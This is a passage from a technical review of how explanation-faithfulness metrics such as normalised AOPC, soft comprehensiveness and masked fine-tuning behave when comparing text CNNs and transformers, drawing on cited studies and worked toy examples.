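Jiang, Khorram and Li ran a related experiment on images (*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, 2022). They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. They then removed patches from these sets and counted how many of the reduced sets still kept half the confidence.

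The counts were about 300 per image for two older CNNs and between 2,400 and 7,300 for four transformers. In the older CNNs, losing part of a set usually destroyed the confidence, though another set could often take its place. The transformers behaved more like a sum, losing confidence gradually. The CNNs therefore combined AND with OR, so the two kinds of model can't simply be labeled OR for CNNs and AND for transformers.

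The type of normalisation mattered more than the architecture. Jiang and colleagues replaced the layer normalisation in a transformer, which rescales activations across channels, with the batch normalisation common in image CNNs, which rescales each channel separately. The count fell by nearly 80%. The same change had the same effect in a modern CNN that originally used layer normalisation. Kim's text CNN has neither kind, so these results don't show what its count would be.

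### Rescaling between the best and worst orders

Edin and colleagues' remedy is normalised AOPC, which places each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can reach for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

This form comes from the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which looks like an error because every score would then lie between −1 and 0. With the algorithm's form, the ideal score is 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

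With rescaling, the spread and concentrated models both get the maximum comprehensiveness score of 1. Rescaling can also reverse a comparison. An attribution that ranks the words 1, 2, 3, 4 has a raw score of 0.60 for the OR model and 0.85 for the AND model. After rescaling, it scores 1.00 for the OR model, because no order does better, and 0.73 for the AND model.

The costly step is finding the limits. An exhaustive search tries every order, and twelve words have 479 million orders. (The output depends only on which words are missing, so a program that stores its results needs to run the model on only 4,096 versions of the text. Even so, the number doubles with every extra word.) For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number $B$ of promising orders:

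1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order in the beam by every token that it doesn't yet contain.
3. For each extended order, mask its tokens, run the model, and add the fall in output to that order's running total.
4. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the orders contain all $n$ tokens, then divide the best total by $n$ to get the upper limit.
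6. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals, to get the lower limit.

The two searches take about $B n^2$ runs of the model, compared with $n$ for an ordinary AOPC score. With a beam of 5 on an A100 GPU, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A thousand texts of 512 tokens would take about a week. But the limits don't depend on the attribution method, so a researcher needs to find them only once for each model and dataset.

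A beam search can miss the best deletion order, which makes the upper limit too low and the rescaled scores too high. Edin and colleagues choose a beam size by doubling it until the limits stop changing. On texts short enough for an exhaustive search, a beam of 5 gave nearly the same rescaled scores as the exhaustive search.

### What rescaling does to real rankings

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public models, using eight attribution methods to explain the models' predictions. Six were BERT and RoBERTa models trained on Yelp reviews, IMDB or SST-2. Three were trained on AG News (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and three on the sentence pairs of SNLI (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2).

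On very short Yelp reviews, with a median of five words, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was typically around 0.3 for the RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for the BERT model trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The models differ in both training data and architecture, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling scores even when two models differ only in their random seed.

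They then compared the rankings before and after rescaling on longer texts. A Kendall coefficient of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
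| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rescaling changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where the ranking of models did not change.

The size of the change varies a lot. Six models form 15 pairs, so if each coefficient is an average over the attribution methods, the 0.87 for comprehensiveness on Yelp means that about one pair switched order, and the 0.47 for sufficiency means that about four did. AG News has only three models, and its 0.25 corresponds to slightly more than one switch among three pairs. Raw comprehensiveness thus ranked the sentiment models almost as well as the rescaled version, but raw sufficiency did not.

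For a single text and model, rescaling can't change the order of two methods at all. It subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number. The order can change only in an average over several texts, because rescaling gives more weight to texts with narrow limits. Suppose that AOPC can range from 0 to 0.8 on one text and from 0 to 0.2 on another:

| | Wide-range text | Narrow-range text | Raw average | Rescaled average |
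|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.81 |

Method A causes the larger total fall, but method B comes closer to the best order on the average text. Such cases seem uncommon, since most of the coefficients for methods are at least 0.9. Edin and colleagues say that comparisons within one model probably don't need rescaling, though they have not tested enough models and datasets to rule out the need.

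The effect was larger on short texts. The table below gives the comprehensiveness of DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution through every component of a transformer. DecompX was the best of the methods on the longer Yelp reviews.

| Model | Long Yelp reviews: raw | Rescaled | Short Yelp reviews: raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Yelp | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
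| BERT trained on IMDB | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa trained on IMDB | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The two BERT models swap ranks on the short reviews, but all three models keep their order on the long ones. Edin and colleagues suspect that long texts contain many words the model doesn't use. Removing those words changes nothing, so the raw scores are already close to their ideal values.

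The limits stabilised at a beam of 5 on every dataset except AG News, which needed a beam of about 1,000 even though its texts are shorter than the Yelp reviews. For a 37-word news item, a beam that large takes about 1.4 million model runs instead of 37. Edin and colleagues speculate that AG News models have groups of words that affect the output only when all of them are removed. A narrow beam would discard such a group early, because removing its first few words doesn't change the output. The OR model has the same structure, since removing word 1 has no effect until word 2 is removed too.

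### What the rescaled score still depends on

Rescaling only slightly narrowed the gap between the two IMDB models in the table above. On long reviews, their scores differ by 0.34 before rescaling and by 0.31 after it (0.75 and 0.44). The limits therefore explain only a small part of the difference between these models, which were trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa processes text in a way that conflicts with what current attribution methods assume, such as that words contribute independently. They have not checked this against the model's internal workings.

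Another possibility is that the limits are misleading, because the search finds them on damaged text. It selects the deletions that lower the output most, whether they remove evidence or only disrupt the model. An attribution that ranks the evidence correctly then scores below 1 because it doesn't predict the disruptive deletions.

Training can also change the limits on a model's score. Hase and colleagues searched randomly for the best comprehensiveness, which in effect estimated the upper limit, and their estimate was lower for models trained on damaged copies of the texts.

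Edin and colleagues replaced words in GPT-2's input with the end-of-sequence token. On SNLI, LIME's raw AOPC was 0.56 whether the highest-scored or the lowest-scored words were replaced first. After rescaling, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. The order still made almost no difference, so even the rescaled test was not measuring the attribution. This is probably because an end-of-sequence token in mid-sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces.

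Rescaling also can't detect a model built to score well. Using the method described earlier, Hsia and colleagues raised the comprehensiveness of attention explanations for film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89. A score that high is close to the maximum for any model, so it would stay high after rescaling.

Another problem, which Edin and colleagues don't discuss, is that the score expected by chance depends on the model. In the toy examples, a random ranking of the words gets an average rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.50 for the two additive models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A score of 0.60 is therefore well above chance for the OR model but below chance for the AND model. The experiments tested eight attribution methods but no random ranking, so it is unclear how far above chance the scores of 0.75 and 0.44 are.

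Zhou and Shah, whose beam search inspired the one above, used it to find the explanation with the best possible comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They argue that anyone who accepts these metrics as the measure of quality might as well use the search result as the explanation. A rescaled score measures how close a method comes to that result, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the result describes what the model does with intact text.

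### Has anyone rescaled scores across CNNs and transformers?

All twelve of Edin and colleagues' models are transformers. Other researchers have used cheaper corrections, some of them on a wider range of models.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, divide comprehensiveness by the "null difference", which is the fall in probability when the model receives an empty text. They compared logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa, but no CNN. The explanations were the same for every model, because they were passages that people had marked. On five of six datasets, these passages alone preserved RoBERTa's prediction less well than those of logistic regression or random forests, even though RoBERTa was more accurate. Carton and colleagues conclude that such scores depend heavily on the model. (Part of the difference may be real, since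 the same passage can be a faithful explanation of one model and not of another.)

The null difference takes only one extra run per text, and it corrects for a model's confidence and default class but not for how the model combines words. All four toy models output 1 for the full text and 0 for the empty one, so the correction would leave their scores at 0.75, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.925. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) still uses it for a "fairer comparison across models".

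A different approach is to measure each score against random removal. *EvalAttAI* (2023), one of the eleven studies that Edin and colleagues question, rescales its results so that random removal equals one. This would help with the toy models' differing chance levels, but it doesn't adjust for the upper limit. Its models are image networks: an ordinary ResNet, one trained to resist attacks, and a Bayesian CNN.

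Jiang and colleagues rescale scores across CNNs and transformers. They subtract each network's average confidence on fully blurred images, then divide by the difference between its confidence on the originals and on the blurred ones. That difference resembles the null difference, but is computed once per network. They use the rescaled scores to test whether regions that matter for one network also matter for another, not to decide which network has the more faithful explanations.

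The closest comparison to the one needed for text also uses images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, argue that tests with successive deletions can't compare models, because changing only a model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) changes the score. They instead divide each image into 16 patches, delete each patch on its own, and compute the rank correlation between the patches' attribution scores and the resulting drops in output. Making a model more or less confident changes the size of the drops but not their order. They also fine-tune every model on images with a missing patch, so that such images are no longer outside its training data.

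Hesse and colleagues found that attributions generally scored highest for the CNN VGG-16, lower for ResNet-50, a deeper CNN, and lowest for the transformer ViT-B/16. The ranking of the attribution methods stayed fairly stable across the three models. The researchers also found that scores fall as a ResNet gets deeper or wider, and that more accurate models tend to score lower. ViT-B/16 is the most accurate of the three and VGG-16 the least, so the order of their scores may have little to do with whether a model uses attention or convolution.

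A rank correlation would treat the spread and concentrated toy models equally, because the true weights score 1 on both. It can't be used on the OR model, where removing any single word changes nothing, so there is no order to match. The same problem could arise for text classifiers on reviews with redundant praise. No study appears to have applied rank correlation or normalised AOPC to both a text CNN and a transformer.

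### Which comparisons are valid?

The comparisons differ in how much they assume about the models.

| Comparison | Valid? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods on one model | Yes | Same texts, metric and way of removing words. If the averages are close, check whether rescaling reverses them. |
| The ranking of methods on one model with the ranking on another | Yes | Same methods and test settings for both models, with a random baseline and several training seeds for each. |
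| Raw scores on two models | No | This applies even when the models share an architecture. |
| Rescaled scores on two models | Only as a measure of closeness to the best order of removal | Report the limits and each model's random score. |

Comparisons within one model still depend on the metric, as the four-feature example from Shanklin and colleagues showed. We can therefore conclude that LIME beats integrated gradients on comprehensiveness for a given BERT model, but not that LIME is more faithful in general.

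Rankings can be compared between models because each one is made within a single model. "LIME comes first on BERT and last on the CNN" is a meaningful result even if the two models' scores have completely different limits. Atanasova and colleagues' data can support this kind of result, but the CNN's apparent advantage in that study relied on comparing raw areas. The fidelity gaps between BERT and RoBERTa have a similar weakness. Edin and colleagues suspect that decision-flip metrics also favour models that rely on few words, since it takes fewer deletions to change their predictions, and normalised AOPC doesn't correct those metrics.

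## Do other ways of removing words make the test fairer?

Comparisons of explanation methods are valid only if the experimenter removes words in the same way each time, but this rule doesn't specify which way to use. Plain deletion creates texts that nobody would write and shifts the positions of the remaining words. Researchers have proposed gentler ways to remove words and have trained models to handle missing words. Most of this work concerns transformers, and some of it can't be used on a CNN.

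### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, recommend replacing each removed word with the unknown token. The other words then keep their positions, and their attention to one another changes less. In one example, the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07 in the full sentence. Deleting "is" raises it to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the unknown token raises it only to 0.08.

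They advise against the mask token because BERT learned in pre-training to fill masks with words that suit the context. If the model predicts the missing word, its output barely changes and the word looks unimportant. This is a fault only if "absent" means that the model should have no information about what the word was. Kim and colleagues deliberately averaged over likely replacement words.

The attention example covers only one pair of words, and no experiment isolates the effect of the choice of token. Mylonas and colleagues found that their new deletion metric agreed better than an older one with passages marked by people (for BERT, an average correlation of 0.73 versus 0.66). But the new metric also weights the words differently, which may explain the improvement, and agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

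The choice of removal method can matter a lot. In the earlier attention average, two strong words each had a weight of 4 and a value of 2, two neutral words each had a weight of 1 and a value of 0, and the output was 1.60. The table gives the output after each kind of removal, assuming the unknown token also has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.

| Removed | Deletion | Unknown token | Value set to zero, weights fixed |
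|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral word | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| One strong word | 1.33 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| Both strong words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the same strong word lowers the same model's output by anywhere from 0.27 to 0.80. When the unknown token replaces a neutral word, the output no longer rises. Words still interact because the unknown token takes a smaller share of the weight than the strong word it replaces.

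In a one-layer CNN, replacing a word keeps every window in place, and using a zero vector removes only that word's term from a filter's score, as in the early deletion tests on CNNs. BERT still adds a position vector to a zeroed word, rescales the result and passes it to the attention layers, so the word is not absent in the same sense.

### Blocking attention to a word

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested explanations of Llama 3.1-8B without changing the text. They altered the attention mask, which controls which tokens each token can draw on, so that no token could draw on the removed one. This keeps every token in its original position.

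The test used 350 questions about short passages and blocked up to 20% of each passage's tokens. It blocked the least important tokens first in one run and the most important first in another, then compared how well the model's answers held up. The result is the difference between the two runs, so any damage that doesn't depend on the order cancels out. On a measure of how closely the text of the answers matched, random importance scores got −0.006, close to the expected zero.

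AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, scored 0.323. Lan and colleagues' method, which looks for tokens that receive strong attention in every layer, scored 0.315. AtMan scored only 0.055, even though it resembles the test in rating tokens by changing attention and observing the output.

Blocking attention only partly solves the problem. The remaining weights are still scaled up to sum to one, so in the four-word average above, blocking a word gives the same outputs as deleting it. Blocking improves on deletion by keeping the remaining words in their original positions, but Lan and colleagues did not measure how large this improvement is.

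A CNN has no attention to block. The nearest equivalent would be to discard every window that contains the word, then max-pool the rest. This would create no new windows, but it would also remove some of the evidence from neighbouring words. With five-word windows, removing one word from the middle of a text would discard five windows, which together cover nine words.

### Removing part of a word

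Zhao and Aletras wanted to damage the text less and also to use the size of each attribution score, which ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore beyond the ranking. Their soft versions of the two metrics set random entries of each token's vector to zero:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's vector, and each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. For a token with an attribution score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, soft comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$ and soft sufficiency uses $q_i = a_i$. Neither test uses a cut-off to separate "top" tokens from the rest. A token with a score of 0.8, for example, loses about 80% of its vector's entries in the first test and 20% in the second.

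They compared the diagnosticity of the soft metrics with that of the ordinary hard ones, using the transformers and attribution methods described earlier. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the metric gave the real attribution a better score than the random one.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: hard | Soft | Sufficiency: hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 40.9 | 43.1 | 38.4 | 46.7 |
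| Medical trial summaries | 31.5 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| News items | 41.6 | 64.9 | 38.5 | 29.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 43.4 | 40.6 | 28.2 | 52.7 |
| Average | 39.4 | 52.9 | 34.9 | 46.2 |

The soft version did better in six of the eight comparisons. (The paper's text swaps the two exceptions.) The improvement was largest on the medical summaries, which are long, while on single sentences soft comprehensiveness gained only two points. Even then, the real attribution scored better on soft sufficiency less than half the time.

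Soft metrics also treat scores as probabilities, although most attribution methods weren't designed to produce probabilities. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but makes soft comprehensiveness remove half as much. High scores help on both metrics, because they remove more in the comprehensiveness test and keep more in the sufficiency test. For one news item, hard comprehensiveness was 0.186 for integrated gradients and 0.194 for random scores, while soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and 0.003. A difference in the total amount removed could produce a gap like that, but it can't explain all the results, since on news items soft comprehensiveness did better than the hard version and soft sufficiency did worse.

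Soft removal works on any network that starts from word vectors. In a CNN, a word's average contribution to a filter's score shrinks in proportion to the share of its vector that is zeroed. But Zhao and Aletras tested only transformers, and training may not prepare the two architectures equally for partial vectors. BERT's training randomly zeroes 10% of the entries in its token vectors, while Kim's CNN applies such noise only after max-pooling.

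### Removing the same amount for every explanation

Huang and Chan correct the unequal amounts in a version of the soft metrics for large language models, which zeroes whole token vectors instead of parts. They raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average reaches a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one attribution gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but a soft sufficiency test keeps an average of 1.8 words for the first and 1.26 for the second. With a target mean score of 0.42, the first needs $\alpha = 2$ and the second $\alpha = 1$, which makes their scores identical.

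Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, average over 15 random masks at each, and report the area under the curve. On film-review sentences with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when about half to two thirds of the words remained on average. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or whether the attributions rank the top words badly.

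Another difficulty is that the metrics divide the change in output by the change from zeroing every word. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, comprehensiveness for one of the two language models ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, so removing some words changed the output more than removing all of them. These large values dominate the average over five datasets. Grad-ELLM, the attribution method that Huang and Chan propose, has the highest average for that model, but without BoolQ it would come fourth of eight.

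The test has also been run with the attention weights held at their values for the original text, so that removing a word affects only the content that other tokens receive. The last column of the table of attention averages shows this kind of removal. A close counterpart for a CNN would keep each filter's original winning window and recompute only that window's score. Of all the options, this pair of methods would probably treat the two architectures most alike. But it would test how each model processed the original text, and most users of a deletion test want to know what the model would do without the word.

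### Retraining on masked texts

The remedies so far leave the model as it is. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining it instead, in a test for image classifiers called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, discuss the method and its later adaptation to text. The text version works roughly as follows:

1. Compute attributions for the texts in the training and test sets.
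2. Mask the top-scored share of tokens in each text, for example 10%.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its accuracy.
4. Do the same with random masks. A good attribution should lower accuracy more than random masks do.
5. Repeat for larger shares.

Masks appear throughout the new model's training, so masked text is no longer out of distribution for it. The procedure also works the same way on a CNN and a transformer.

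However, redundant evidence can make a good attribution look bad. If "superb" is masked, the retrained model can learn from "brilliant" instead, and accuracy stays high. Recursive-ROAR, the text version, therefore recomputes the attributions after each round of masking, so that "brilliant" can rank highest once "superb" is masked.

Madsen and colleagues also object that retraining leaks the correct label. For example, masks might always cover the praise in positive reviews and the complaints in negative ones. A review with only complaints left would then probably be positive, and the new model could learn this. Retraining is also computationally demanding, since testing five attribution methods at ten masking levels with five random seeds would require training 250 models.

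The most serious problem is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. When retrained, a CNN and a transformer may be good at learning from different parts of the remaining text. Comparing their accuracies would measure how much evidence each architecture can find in the masked texts, but not whether the attributions described the original models.

### Training with masks from the start

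Madsen and colleagues propose masked fine-tuning, which means training the model once on both complete and masked texts, then using and testing that same model. Half the texts in each training batch stay complete. For each text in the other half, the procedure draws a share between 0% and 100% and masks that share of its tokens at random. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained BERT on damaged copies of texts, but with a fixed number of damaged tokens.

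The experiments with masked fine-tuning covered two sizes of RoBERTa and 16 datasets, with five seeds each. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On fully masked texts, RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class, so a mask is not neutral for them. Models with masked fine-tuning did about as well as that rule.

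A statistical test then checked whether masking a text's top-scored tokens produced unusual vectors inside the model. The masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. Passing doesn't prove that the model treats masks as missing information, though failing would have been good evidence that it doesn't.

The faithfulness score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for random masks and one for masks that follow the attribution. A score of 100% means accuracy immediately falls to its level for fully masked texts. The table compares these scores with those from Recursive-ROAR for three attribution methods that ignore whether a token counts for or against the class. bAbI-2 is an artificial question-answering task.

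| Method | SST-2: masked fine-tuning | SST-2: retraining | bAbI-2: masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2: retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 40 | 26 | 96 | 58 |
| Input × gradient | 24 | 19 | 92 | 48 |
| Integrated gradients | 45 | 33 | 98 | 42 |

The two tests rank the methods alike on SST-2. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients has the lowest score under retraining and the highest under masked fine-tuning, though the masked fine-tuning scores are close together. Madsen and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The two tests use different models, and a higher score doesn't show which test is more accurate. Madsen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness without masked fine-tuning because they consider the metric invalid for models trained without it.

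Methods that mask words, such as word omission, scored highest overall. Much of their lead on SST-2 came from keeping the sign of each score. With signs, word omission's curve was on average 51.6 points below the random one, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients. Without signs, the gaps were 16.6 and 13.7. A signed ranking can remove the evidence for a class while leaving the evidence against it, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer and can take accuracy below chance.

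This test also recomputes the attribution each time it masks another 10% of the tokens. That deals with redundancy, but the score then measures a series of attributions for increasingly masked texts, of which a user normally sees only the first.

An experimenter could also train a text CNN on masked copies, much as Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned image CNNs and a transformer on pictures with missing patches. It may work less well, though. Madsen and colleagues credit their success partly to the spare capacity of large language models and partly to pre-training that already included masks. A one-layer CNN has little spare capacity and no such pre-training, so it might lose accuracy on complete texts. Both CNNs and transformers trained this way might also come to rely on redundant evidence, as Hase and colleagues' models may have done.

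Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea during pre-training. Their model, Steerling-8B, generates text by filling in masks. Training masks anywhere from none to all of a block of text, so the model learns to treat the mask token as a sign that information is missing. For an attribution to be faithful, they require that its scores predict the effects of changing the input and that the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way. Ordinary GPT-style training does not meet the second condition because it normally includes no masks. Steerling-8B's benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

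Masking a word in Steerling-8B meets the second condition, but the attribution method used with it meets that condition only in part. The method runs integrated gradients from the mask token's vector to the word's vector. In training, each position held either a mask or a word, never a blend, so the model saw only the ends of this path, although its developers describe the path as one that the model trained on. The objection from Mylonas and colleagues is also stronger here, because a model built to fill in masks should be very good at guessing the missing word.

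### Should each architecture have its own removal?

In image classification, removing part of the input can affect a CNN differently from a transformer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared ResNet-50, a CNN, with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. A vision transformer reads an image as a set of patches that each carry their own position, so some can be omitted. An image CNN needs a complete grid, so the researchers blacked patches out instead. The CNN then often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first.

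The next deletion test used four sets of word scores: LIME scores from the model itself, from a copy trained with a different seed, and from the other architecture, plus random scores. On the CNN, all four sets flipped predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the model's own LIME scores flipped the most predictions and random scores flipped few.

The apparent difference between the transformer and the CNN in this result came mostly from how patches were removed, so it doesn't show that LIME can explain only the transformer. When Jain and colleagues retrained both models on images with half the patches missing, the test separated the four explanations on the CNN as well, and the CNN's own explanation came first. The transformer's results hardly changed.

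Transformers' advantage over CNNs in handling removed image regions partly reverses in text. A max-pooled text CNN accepts texts of any length and has no position vectors, so it handles a deleted word better than an image CNN handles a missing image region. BERT normally renumbers the remaining words after a deletion, whereas a vision transformer's patches keep their original positions. Replacing words with zero vectors probably works best for a one-layer text CNN, and replacing them with mask tokens probably works best for BERT once it has been fine-tuned on masked text.

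If each network is tested with the removal method that suits it, part of any gap between their scores may come from the difference in method. In the attention average, changing only the removal method made the fall for one word three times as large. Normalised AOPC would correct for some of this, because its limits are calculated with the same removal method as the score, but it can't make two different methods test the same thing. If both networks are tested with the same method, such as replacing words with the unknown token, the altered text may be less familiar to one network than to the other.

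Work on large language models hasn't settled on a common way to remove text either, even though these models have similar architectures. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces top tokens with whitespace, while *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets their vectors to zero. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* removes whole sentences, which keeps the remaining sentences grammatical. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. Using these tokens as replacements had made the order of removal almost irrelevant in Edin and colleagues' test of GPT-2, but the attribution-graph method still beat its baselines in all 40 of its main tests, by 11% on average, so the problem may not be universal.

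Training a text CNN and a transformer with the same masking scheme would come closest to removing words from both in the same way, since each could learn its own signal for a missing word. Results from images suggest that this training would change one network's behaviour much more than the other's, and the comparison would then apply only to models trained this way. For models without this training, an experimenter can rank the attribution methods within each network three times, using deletion, unknown tokens and zero vectors. If LIME beats integrated gradients on BERT but loses to it on the CNN in all three rankings, the removal method probably doesn't explain the difference.
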